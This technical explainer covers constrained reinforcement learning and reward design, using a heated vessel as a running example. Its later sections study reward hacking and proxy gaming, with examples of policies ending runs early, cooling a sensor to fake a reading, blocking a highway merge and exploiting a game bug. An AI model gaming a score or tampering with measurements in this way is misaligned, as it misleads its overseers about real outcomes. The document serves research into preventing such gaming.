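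Squared tracking errors are also nearly flat near the set point. When Bloor and colleagues trained DDPG policies for 15,000 steps with different tracking rewards, the squared error made learning slow in that region. The absolute error gave a steady signal, and the policy trained with it tracked well.

The threshold of 2·(a − L) for the linear penalty is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. Designers rarely know this number in advance, and it changes with the process. If a new recipe raises the best temperature to 128 °C, the required weight rises from 8 to 12. A policy trained with the old weight would then hold the vessel at 124 °C.

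Random variation raises the required weight much further. Suppose the temperature varies around its mean m with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the policy can choose only the mean. Raising the mean slightly increases the average linear penalty by λ times the share of time above the limit. At the best mean, this equals the improvement in the tracking score:

λ · P(T > L) = 2·(a − m)

| Weight λ | Best mean temperature | Share of time above 122 °C |
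|---|---|---|
| 8 | 122.5 °C | 86% |
| 100 | 121.3 °C | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 120.8 °C | 1.0% |
| 8,150 | 120.5 °C | 0.13% |

Once variation is included, the weight that was just sufficient before leaves the vessel over its limit most of the time. Reproducing a back-off of three standard deviations requires a weight about a thousand times as large. Learning with such a large weight is hard because the algorithm has to estimate the penalty for violations from a few very large values. With λ at 8,150, a typical step scores about 30, while one step in 740 adds more than 1,000 on average.

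A policy may also violate a heavily penalised limit to avoid another penalty. In Brandner and colleagues' reactor, the temperature set point is 126 °C, so tracking it gives no reason to exceed the upper limit of 140 °C. The reward deducts 100 points per step for each degree above the limit, so an excess of 0.1 °C loses 10 points per step. But it deducts 25 points for moving a control input across half its range in one step. Runs can start anywhere within the bounds, including just below 140 °C, and a policy that starts there may earn a higher reward by accepting a small excess than by correcting it abruptly. Brandner and colleagues warn that even the optimal policy may slightly violate the limits.

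### When a violation ends the run

Simulators often stop a run when the process crosses a hard limit, just as the trip stops a batch. If the reward is always negative, stopping early can give a higher total. Suppose a policy can't get the vessel closer than 2 °C to its set point, so each step's reward is −4. A full run of 60 steps then totals −240. If the policy trips the heater at step 5 and the run ends there without a further penalty, the total is −20. An algorithm that maximises total reward will learn to trip the heater as early as possible.

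Adding 10 points to every step reverses the ranking, because the full run then scores 360 and the short one 30. In runs of fixed length, such a constant would not change which policy is best. It matters here because the policy can affect how long the run lasts.

A designer can keep the original reward and subtract more than 220 points for the shutdown. The designer can also let the simulation continue to step 60 with the heater off. The vessel then cools and the error grows, so the shutdown lowers the total reward without a separate penalty.

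Some training methods use termination deliberately. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) used a method called constraints as terminations to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. The robot had to position its gripper accurately while on rough ground under lunar gravity. At each step, the algorithm divides each violation by the largest it has seen for that limit, and converts the highest result into a probability δ. It then multiplies the current reward and all future reward by 1 − δ, which reduces the reward for a violation without stopping the robot.

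A limit is hard if the maximum value of δ is 1, so that any violation removes all later reward. It is soft if the maximum is lower, in which case a policy may gain reward from a small violation. Suppose a policy earns 1 point a step within the limit and 1.1 points just outside it, and each later step counts 1 per cent less than the one before. Staying inside earns 100 points in total. Staying outside earns 55 if δ is 1 per cent, but 105 if δ is 0.05 per cent. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore describe soft limits as strong preferences rather than guarantees.

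Negative rewards also cause a problem in this method, because violating a limit reduces the penalty. If a policy would lose 10 points for using too much power but a simultaneous violation sets δ to 0.5, it loses only 5. If it violates a hard limit, it loses nothing. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore rewrite every such penalty as a reward that is never negative, for instance one that is high when power use is low. In simulation, the trained policy placed the gripper with average errors of 3.22 centimetres and 6.83 degrees, violated no hard limits, and spent up to ten times less time violating soft limits than a policy trained without constraints.

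### Giving the policy a budget

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit out of the reward and counts violations as a separate cost. A common choice is a cost of 1 for every step outside the limit. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost stays within a budget d:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, and R and C are averages over many runs. The designer chooses a number of violations, which is easier to discuss with a plant's operators than a penalty weight.

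The usual way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which searches for the right penalty weight during training. The algorithm runs the current policy and measures its average cost. It improves the policy on the reward minus λ times the cost, then adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(C − d))

Here α sets how fast the weight λ changes. The weight grows while the policy's cost exceeds the budget and shrinks once the cost falls below it.

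In practice, the cost often swings above and below the budget during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained that this happens because the weight adds up past violations, just as the integral term of a PID controller adds up past errors. The method is therefore integral control with no damping except from the learning process.

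The vessel example from the previous part shows the effect. Let training adjust the temperature x and the weight λ continuously, where a dash now means a rate of change in training time:

- x′ = −2·(x − a) − λ
- λ′ = α·(x − L)

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

x″ + 2x′ + α·(x − L) = 0

This is the equation of a standard second-order loop with a natural frequency of √α and a damping ratio of 1/√α. With α = 4, the damping ratio is 0.5. If training starts at the unrestricted optimum of 126 °C, the temperature falls below the limit to about 121.35 °C and then rises to 122.1 °C, so the policy violates the limit a second time. A slower adjustment with α = 1 removes the oscillation, but the policy takes longer to reach the limit and violates it during that time.

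Stooke and colleagues added proportional and derivative terms to the weight. In the example, a proportional term of strength β changes the middle coefficient from 2 to 2 + β, so β = 2 stops the oscillation even with α = 4. They also trained a simulated robot with a cost budget of 200. Its cost oscillated throughout training under the ordinary method but stayed within the budget under theirs. However, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) still describes Lagrangian methods, including this one, as very sensitive to their settings.

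Damping the oscillation doesn't make a policy use less of its budget. Stooke and colleagues describe the budget as a set point that the system should maintain. Whenever violations drop below it, λ falls, which reduces the penalty for each violation, and the policy violates the limit more often. Violations stay below the budget only if λ reaches zero, which means that more of them would earn no extra reward. In most tasks of interest, more violations would earn extra reward, because a robot moves faster when it takes less care and a reactor produces more when it runs hotter. The best policy then uses the whole budget, for the same reason that the best permitted score usually lies on the limit.

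### What an average budget allows

A budget for the average cost does not restrict how the cost is spread over runs. If each step outside the limit costs 1 and runs last 1,000 steps, as in several common test tasks, a budget of 25 allows the policy to be outside the limit for 2.5 per cent of every run, or for the whole of one run in 40 and none of the others.

A small cost in every run and a large cost in a few runs can have the same average, but which is worse depends on the limit. On the vessel, a single step above 122 °C stops production, so a small cost in every run would mean that no batch ever finishes. Losing one batch in 40 would be much better. Where a long exposure can ruin equipment that a brief one leaves unharmed, the small cost in every run is better.

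A stricter measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5 per cent, which is the average cost over the worst 5 per cent of runs. If every run has a cost of 25, the CVaR is also 25. If one run in 100 has a cost of 2,500 and the rest have none, the worst five runs average 500. Capping the CVaR at 25 would therefore allow the first pattern and exclude the second.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, train policies under such a cap, but they apply it to single steps pooled from all runs. This captures unusually severe violations at single steps, such as a robot moving far above its speed limit, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that breaks a limit briefly in every run from one that breaks it throughout a few runs. If the cost is always 0 or 1, the CVaR at 5 per cent is 20 times the share of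 steps in violation (up to a maximum of 1), so the cap works as a tighter average budget.

Their navigation tests have costs of this kind. The baseline is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm, without any constraint.

| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, with CVaR cap | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, with CVaR cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
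| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The cap reduced cost to zero in the runs shown, but it also reduced reward by 35 to 89 per cent in three tasks. In the Button task, hardly any useful performance remained. In the Push task, the constrained policy did better than the unconstrained one, so staying safe and doing the task don't always conflict. Each figure averages ten runs, and a policy that breaks the limit in one run out of ten would still produce ten clean runs about 35 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues report that no other PPO-based method in the benchmark's published results reached zero cost. The table compares the constrained policy with an unconstrained one, so the improvement due to the risk measure can't be separated from the improvement due to a very strict limit.

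### Staying inside the boundary

Most penalty methods act only after a policy has exceeded its budget, so up to that point nothing counteracts the reward. Hazra and colleagues add a small incentive for staying below it. Let y be the cost minus the budget. Their penalty is

- y, if y is zero or more
- α·(exp(y/α) − 1), if y is negative

multiplied by a weight η. (This α is a setting of the penalty, not the adjustment rate above.) Below the budget the penalty becomes negative, which makes it a bonus, but the bonus never exceeds α times η. A policy therefore gains little by retreating far from the boundary, where it might stop doing its task.

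The incentive acts as an automatic back-off when applied to the vessel's temperature. With α = 0.5 °C and η = 16, twice the multiplier of 8, the best temperature is 0.3 °C below the limit. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that any weight at least as large as the multiplier leads to a solution of the original constrained problem. That is true of an ordinary linear penalty, but it can't hold exactly here, because the original problem has its optimum on the limit and the incentive is meant to create a small margin below it.

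They tested the method with a cost budget of 25 in three families of simulated tasks. It had the lowest overall cost violations in two of them and came slightly behind the best method in the third, for which they had set α to 0.1. In a separate comparison on two running robots, reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations, while values above 0.5 brought little further improvement. The incentive also fades quickly. By the formula, with α at 0.5, its slope has fallen to 2 per cent of its initial value when the cost is 2 units below the budget. It therefore steers a policy to a cost just under 25 and does hardly anything to push the cost towards zero.

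Policies can also exceed a budget because the algorithm underestimates their cost. Many algorithms train a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the cost that will follow each action. When a policy is over its budget, the algorithm favours actions with a low estimated cost, so it tends to pick those whose cost it has underestimated. If two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12, the lower estimate is 8 in three cases out of four, so on average it is 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8.

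In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the critics' cost estimates with the average true cost over 1,000 runs, for the method of Stooke and colleagues and for an older method. Both methods consistently underestimated the cost. This makes dangerous states look safe, so the policy returns to them for their reward.

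To correct the critic's cost estimates, Gao and colleagues store recent unsafe states in a memory and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. The algorithm compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory. It increases the extra cost when the critic's estimates are too low and reduces it when they are too high. In their tests, the estimates moved close to the true values and violations fell, while the reward was similar to or better than that of other methods. Adding a fixed 3, 5 or 15 to every estimate worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3, so the benefit didn't come simply from raising the estimates.

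Gao and colleagues report zero constraint violations throughout training on their speed-limit tasks. The budget in these tasks was 25, so this may mean only that the average cost stayed below 25, and the robots may still have exceeded the speed limit at times. They also tested a budget of zero in one navigation task and report that the policy complied. In one task, the method of Stooke and colleagues earned a higher reward but exceeded the budget, so Gao and colleagues don't count the higher reward as better performance.

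### Safety filters

With all these methods, a policy learns about a limit from violations or estimates of them, so it may cross the limit many times before it learns to stay within it. A safety filter instead checks the policy's actions at run time and replaces the dangerous ones. It has three parts: a monitor that calculates the remaining margin, a fallback controller that can keep the process safe, and a rule for switching between the policy and the fallback.

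On the vessel, the fallback would switch the heater off. The heating element stays hot after that, with a lag of 1 minute, so a vessel warming at 3 °C a minute can rise by up to another 3 °C. The filter therefore has to add one minute's rise to the present temperature and act when the sum reaches 122 °C. It would take over at 119 °C if the vessel were warming at 3 °C a minute, and at 121.5 °C if it were warming at 0.5 °C a minute.

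In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared filters with other methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor, and steering a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The table gives the average number of safety violations for each method over five training runs. These are counts, not rates, so they can't be compared between tasks.

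| Method | Cart and pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian method | 99.2 | 23.6 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Filter that adjusts the action | 43.8 | 13.4 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Filter that switches to a fallback | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In three of the four tasks, the Lagrangian method had more violations than the algorithm without any safety mechanism. It needs violations to learn from, and may need much more training than these tests allowed. The filters' results varied widely, and one that changes the policy's action only as much as its safety condition requires did badly on the four-legged robot.

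Switching to a fallback prevented nearly all violations, but it can interfere with learning. Suppose the vessel's policy outputs a command for 60 per cent power in one run and 100 per cent in another, and the filter switches the heater off both times. The outcomes are identical, so the algorithm can't learn that the second command was worse. Cao and colleagues showed this effect on the cart. The fallback controller always steered it to the centre of the track, but the task was to hold it 10 or 20 centimetres from the centre. The filter intervened less and less often until about 20,000 steps, when the improvement stopped and the policy kept triggering the filter. A policy trained this way may depend on its filter and could be unsafe without it.

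AutoSafe, their own method, blends the two controllers gradually. It applies

action = (1 − w)·(policy's action) + w·(fallback's action)

where the weight w rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. Even close to the boundary, the policy's choice still has some influence on the outcome, so the algorithm can learn from it. Random exploration also shrinks as w rises. On the quadrotor, AutoSafe reached an average total reward of 741, compared with 17.5 for the switching filter and 132 for the adjusting one. Cao and colleagues also trained it on a real cart and pole in three runs.

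Training also adjusts how sharply w, the fallback's weight, rises, in order to increase the reward. When half the margin is left, the fallback has a weight of 38 per cent at a sharpness of 1 and 8 per cent at a sharpness of 5. As Cao and colleagues moved the cart's target further from the centre, where the fallback was less useful, training produced a higher sharpness. This postponed the intervention until the cart was closer to the boundary, again using up margin to increase the reward. Training couldn't remove the last safeguard, because a fixed rule gives the fallback full control at the boundary.

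A filter protects a process only if its fallback can keep the process safe. On the vessel, for example, switching off the heater can't stop a delivery of hot feed from warming the liquid past 122 °C. Designing a fallback that works takes a reasonably accurate model, which Cao and colleagues name as a limitation, along with disturbances and limits that change over time.

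## When a good control score counts as proxy gaming

A controller can have the best possible ISE and still trip the vessel's heater. Proxy gaming means raising a proxy score in ways that don't serve, or even harm, the score's purpose. To recognise it, an evaluator needs a second ranking of outcomes, which researchers call the true reward. Designers can rarely write the true reward down in full, but a simple version is enough for the vessel. It falls as the squared tracking error grows, and it drops steeply if the heater trips.

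### Scores that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies A and B for which

proxy(A) > proxy(B) but true(A) < true(B)

where each value is an average over many runs. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, and the proxy is unhackable. On the vessel, the controller with a damping ratio of 0.5 has an ISE of 400 and trips the heater, while the one with 0.7 has an ISE of 423 and finishes the batch. ISE is therefore hackable.

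Leaving something out of a score doesn't always have this effect. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only two of them is unhackable, because one extra counted room is worth at least as much as the uncounted one. A reward that counts only one room is hackable, because cleaning that room scores better than cleaning the other two. An omission is harmless if everything omitted together matters less than the smallest thing the score counts. A score for the vessel could leave out a few pence of electricity, but not a trip, which costs more than any difference in tracking.

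No omission is safe once policies can act at random. Suppose that two rewards never rank any two policies in opposite orders. Then one policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both, and we can rescale the rewards so that these policies are worth 1 and 0. Suppose a third policy is worth 0.8 by the proxy and 0.4 by the true reward. A fourth policy picks at random at the start of each run, following the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise, so it is worth 0.6 by both rewards. The third policy beats the fourth by the proxy but loses to it by the true reward, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to any gap between the two values, so every policy must have the same value by both rewards after rescaling.

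Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that choose each action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An unhackable proxy must rank all these policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result also holds when only policies with nearly optimal proxy scores are considered.

If the list of policies is finite, however, some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. For example, a designer who considers only damping ratios of 0.7 and 1.0 can safely choose by ISE, because neither controller trips the heater and the one with the lower ISE is also quicker.

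The definition describes what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also call the definition arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that an optimiser would be very unlikely to find. Almost every tracking score is hackable in this sense, so the label doesn't help an engineer tell a dangerous score from a usable one.

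### Comparison with a reference controller

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more selective definition, based on a reference policy that represents the way people already do the job. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Gaming occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy then earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The correlation requirement excludes scores that never made sense, such as one that rewards a controller for missing its set point. The bad result in that case comes from a wrong instruction rather than gaming.

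Suppose the vessel's reference controller has a damping ratio of 0.7 and never lets the temperature exceed 120.9 °C. The heater doesn't trip in that range, so the true reward is the negative squared error and its correlation with the proxy is 1. The ISE-optimal controller takes the vessel past 122 °C, loses the batch and earns less true reward than the reference, so by this definition it is gaming the proxy. The perfect correlation doesn't prevent this, because it covers only temperatures that the reference controller produces.

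Whether a good score counts as proxy gaming can depend on the reference controller. If the plant's existing controller had a damping ratio of 0.357, it would already trip the heater, and the ISE-optimal controller would do no worse. Using the ISE-optimal controller would therefore not count as gaming, although the plant would still lose every batch. A definition based only on improvement over current practice can't replace a check against the limit.

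### What becomes of the omitted quantities

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a model in which people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, reducing it would free resources for the attributes in the proxy, and the proxy could still rise.

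The vessel's PI controller behaves this way when its gain is the only free setting, because the best ISE is then at infinite gain, with no damping left. The theorem doesn't apply when the natural frequency is fixed and the damping ratio is free. The optimiser then stops at a damping ratio of 0.5, because going lower makes the ISE worse. The vessel still trips, so an omitted quantity can do harm long before it reaches its extreme.

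Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't necessarily costly either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the minimum be bad enough, and that pushing the world too far in any direction be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the typical cause. On the vessel, each further fourfold increase in the PI gain improves the ISE by less, while the peak temperature keeps rising. As long as the automatic shutdown works, it limits the worst outcome to a lost batch rather than a ruined vessel.

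One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is also a true gain. A designer could fix the vessel's damping ratio at 0.7 and raise only the natural frequency, which lowers the ISE without raising the peak. This works only if the designer knows which attributes to hold, which they expect to remain difficult. Their other remedy is to optimise in small steps and revise the proxy after each one to cover the attributes that matter most in the current state. They prove that this improves the true outcome if the system changes slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources.

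### Four ways to arrive at a limit

When a controller runs at or over a limit, the engineer has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause.

A good score may come from planned near-limit operation, in which the designer chooses how far to back off from the limit and accepts a known violation rate. The objective then includes the limit, and the designer wanted the higher score. This isn't gaming by any of the definitions, provided the temperature varies as the designer assumed.

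The problem specification may leave out a limit that the controller should respect, as with the vessel's ISE-optimal controller and Bloor and colleagues' reactor policy without a temperature penalty. The remedy is to add the limit to the specification.

The designer may have included the limit in the reward but given it too little weight, so that the highest-scoring policy still runs the vessel above 122 °C. Adding another term to the reward won't help in this case, because the problem is the existing term's weight.

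Small errors in a reward can matter a great deal when a policy can collect that reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives some value to an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching the goal. In its example, the intermediate state earns a twentieth of the reward for the goal, yet the optimal policy under this reward stays there forever. The same could happen on the vessel if a finished batch earned 100 points and each minute spent warm and ready to react earned 5. If a batch takes an hour including cleaning and refilling, finishing batches earns about 1.7 points a minute, so a policy would score higher by keeping the vessel warm and never finishing a batch.

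A policy may also exploit the simulator or the measurement. It exploits the simulator if it trips the heater early because the simulated run then stops adding up error. If it also controlled a cold feed pipe next to the temperature sensor, it could learn to cool the sensor so that it read 120 °C while the liquid was at 125 °C. Adding a limit on the measured temperature, or raising the penalty for exceeding it, would not stop this, because the reading never crosses the limit. Designers have to correct the simulator or measure the temperature independently.

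Both kinds of exploitation have occurred in simulated tasks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato-watering test, standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered to the robot. A policy optimised for the apparent result earned a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the reference policy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded policies in the Atari game Riverraid for flying an aeroplane for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some policies exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation ran on, so they scored highly while doing nothing.

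### Whether "gaming" is the right word

Setting the derivative of the vessel's ISE to zero gives a damping ratio of 0.5. It would be odd to call this gaming, because the optimiser only minimised the score the designer specified. When a limit is omitted or given too little weight, the mistake is usually in the specification.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the policy an agent finds for it doesn't meet the user's expectations. It attributes this to users' wrong beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to work out what a reward will lead to. For example, a designer who wrongly believed that the heater was too weak to overshoot might write a tracking score that was sensible for the vessel they had in mind.

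One argument for the word "gaming" is that the formal definitions compare outcomes and don't refer to intention, so a one-line formula can meet them as easily as a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues also reserve the term for scores that tracked the purpose well until someone optimised them, a distinction that "misspecified" doesn't convey.

Calling a result gaming can misdirect the repair, because it suggests that the algorithm is at fault and that a better one would help. A better optimiser would only find the ISE minimum more precisely. "Misspecified score" describes an omitted or underweighted limit more usefully, while "gaming" fits exploitation of the measurement more naturally. The ISE-optimal controller does follow its set point more closely by the chosen measure, whereas a policy that cools the sensor improves only the reading. Skalse and colleagues point out that even this boundary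 is imprecise, because a reward could in principle penalise interference with a sensor if the description of the process included the sensor's condition.

### Cars that never merge

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated tasks. They trained policies on each proxy and then measured the true reward. They also varied how capable the policies were, mostly by changing the number of neural network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

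In one task, cars merge onto a highway from an on-ramp. The policy controls the acceleration of some automated cars, and the other cars follow a standard model of human driving. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration, but one proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks stopped the automated car on the ramp so that it never merged.

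Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge and everyone drives at 80 kilometres an hour, the average speed is 80. If the ramp cars stay stopped and the rest drive at 90, the average is almost 82. The second case scores higher even though two cars never arrive, because the score leaves out the requirement that every car reach its destination.

As the networks grew, the policies switched abruptly from merging to blocking. The proxy reward jumped and the true reward fell sharply, a pattern that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have missed the problem. Another increase in capability, letting the policies set acceleration in finer steps, also lowered the true reward but hardly changed the proxy reward.

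Across all nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew in five cases, four of them with a phase transition. The results differ by type of flaw:

| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Different quantities from the true reward | 4 | 3 |
| Right idea, measured in only part of the system | 1 | 1 |

Proxies that gave factors the wrong weights did less damage here than proxies that measured the wrong thing, but nine proxies chosen by the experimenters can't show how common each outcome is. Larger networks are also only one way to strengthen optimisation. In Riverraid, the proxy that underweighted smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors for policies that game a proxy, with mixed results.

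Whether average speed is a good proxy on the merging highway also depends on the reference policy. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over whole runs of their own policies, and found it negative in this task, though positive in the others they checked. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated it step by step under a policy that imitates human drivers, and found it positive. So average speed is a reasonable proxy for true reward when the driving is human-like, but perhaps not under a half-trained policy.

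### Insulin with two opposite objectives

In another task, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes it receives the last four hours of glucose readings and doses and chooses the next dose. The simulator extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

Pan and colleagues used a medical measure of glucose risk as the proxy. Their true reward was based on the patient's expected bill, at $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit caused by low blood sugar, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin. The total cost rose, so the true reward declined, though without a phase transition.

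Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, making the cost of insulin the proxy and the patient's health the true reward. Their optimised policies saved money on insulin but let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A policy that spends freely on insulin to keep risk low therefore counts as a failure in the 2022 experiment and close to ideal in the later one. An observer can't tell from the behaviour alone whether a policy is gaming its proxy. Someone first has to decide what the treatment is for, and few people would put saving money ahead of the patient's health.

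### Staying close to a reference policy

A policy that behaves much like the reference can't stray far into situations where the proxy stops working. Laidlaw and colleagues apply this in training through regularisation, subtracting from the proxy reward a penalty that grows as the policy's behaviour departs from the reference's.

Their penalty compares how often the two policies visit each situation. If the new policy spends a share p of its time in some situation and the reference spends a share q there, the chi-squared divergence is

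D = ∑ p²/q − 1

summed over all situations. Suppose the reference keeps the vessel above 121 °C for 1 per cent of the time, and the new policy raises this to 10 per cent. Then D is 0.82. If the reference had been there for only 0.1 per cent of the time, D would be 9.8. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that developers of language models commonly use for the same purpose, would rise only from 0.14 to 0.37. The chi-squared penalty therefore acts much more strongly against situations that are rare under the reference policy.

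Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and let a be the new policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

( a − √((1 − r²)·D) ) / r

With r = 0.6 and a = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.21 if D is 1.2. If D is 4, the bound is −1, so the policy might be much worse than the reference. The guarantee doesn't apply to a policy that enters situations the reference never visits, as the ISE-optimal controller does when it takes the vessel past 120.9 °C.

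Comparing the situations that policies lead to works better than comparing their actions. Suppose the vessel's surroundings are at 20 °C and it takes 40 per cent power to hold the liquid at 120 °C. A policy that supplied 41 per cent would take almost the same actions, but the liquid would settle at 122.5 °C. With the insulin policies, too, slightly smaller doses led to very different glucose levels.

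The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, for the penalty strength that worked best. The insulin reference policy imitates a PID controller.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy only | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
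| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Optimising the proxy alone made the true reward 25 times worse than the reference in traffic and eight times worse in insulin dosing. With the chi-squared penalty, the policies achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In a third task, setting lockdown rules during a simulated pandemic, they achieved only 11 per cent.

These results depend on choosing the right penalty strength. In the traffic task, a strength of 0.00001 left the true reward at −54.35 thousand, almost as bad as with no penalty, while 0.00004 gave the −1.15 thousand in the table. At 0.00002 the median was good but the five runs varied widely, so at least one was probably still blocking the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strength using the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do. A strength can also be calculated from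 their theory, but this requires r, and measuring r also takes some knowledge of the true reward.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat the true reward as unknown. They consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Each of these rewards is r times the proxy plus a part unrelated to it. In the worst case, the unrelated part is lowest wherever the new policy spends more time than the reference policy did.

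Working this out exactly gives a guaranteed gain of

r·a − √(1 − r²) · √(D − a²)

in the same units as before. With r = 0.6 and a = 1, it is 0.24 for D = 1.2 and −0.79 for D = 4, slightly better in both cases than the earlier guarantee. But the two formulas are positive under exactly the same condition, a² > (1 − r²)·D with a above zero. The newer one gives a more accurate figure without certifying any policy that the older one would reject.

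More of the practical difference may come from how carefully the method estimates the divergence D. Both groups train a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and calculate D from its output. Liu and colleagues found that the original method updated this network too rarely, so its estimates were poor and some policies still visited situations that the reference never did. Training the network more thoroughly made the original method more robust too.

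In the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, the new policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. However, Liu and colleagues left out runs that entered situations the reference policy had never visited, and reported the share of time spent there separately. On the vessel, this would leave out the runs that trip the heater, so an engineer would need to read both figures together. The method also needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues used 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin because those values gave the best worst-case returns.

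A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as commute time and acceleration. A designer can then use the worst-case weights to see which quantities the policy is most likely to sacrifice. This variant lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a quantity missing from the assumed sum.

### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Regularisation limits how far a policy can optimise the flawed score but leaves the score unchanged. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that corrects the score instead. The method trains a policy on the current reward, shows a person pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, and asks which is better. A neural network learns a correction from the answers, the method adds it to the original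 reward, and the cycle repeats.

A wrong ranking can be corrected by raising the reward of the better run or lowering that of the worse one. The method is biased towards lowering, on the assumption that most flawed rewards are too high for bad behaviour. It also discourages changes where the original reward already ranked a pair of runs correctly. On the vessel, an engineer would compare a temperature record that ends in a trip with one that doesn't, and the correction would reduce the reward for steps leading up to 122 °C. The engineer wouldn't need to know the right penalty in advance, but would need to see some trips.

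In the traffic, insulin, pandemic and tomato tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative within the available number of comparisons, including regularisation without comparisons, though its advantage in traffic was not statistically significant. It worked even with a randomly initialised reference policy, whereas regularisation helps little when the reference policy is poor.

The answers came from a program that knew the true reward and made some random errors, rather than from people. Each comparison covered two complete runs. An insulin run has 5,760 five-minute steps, or 20 days of glucose readings, so a doctor might find two of them hard to rank. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues averaged only three training runs per method. They also trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. The traffic and pandemic policies performed as well or better, but the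 insulin policies eventually deteriorated. The repaired insulin reward was therefore good enough for the amount of optimisation used to test it, but stronger optimisation exposed a remaining flaw.

### Language models that design controllers

A language model can do the designer's job by proposing a controller, reading the simulated results and revising the proposal. The same definitions of gaming apply. An evaluator needs to know which score the model is optimising, whether anyone checks the safety limits separately, and how a conventional design performs on both the score and the limits.

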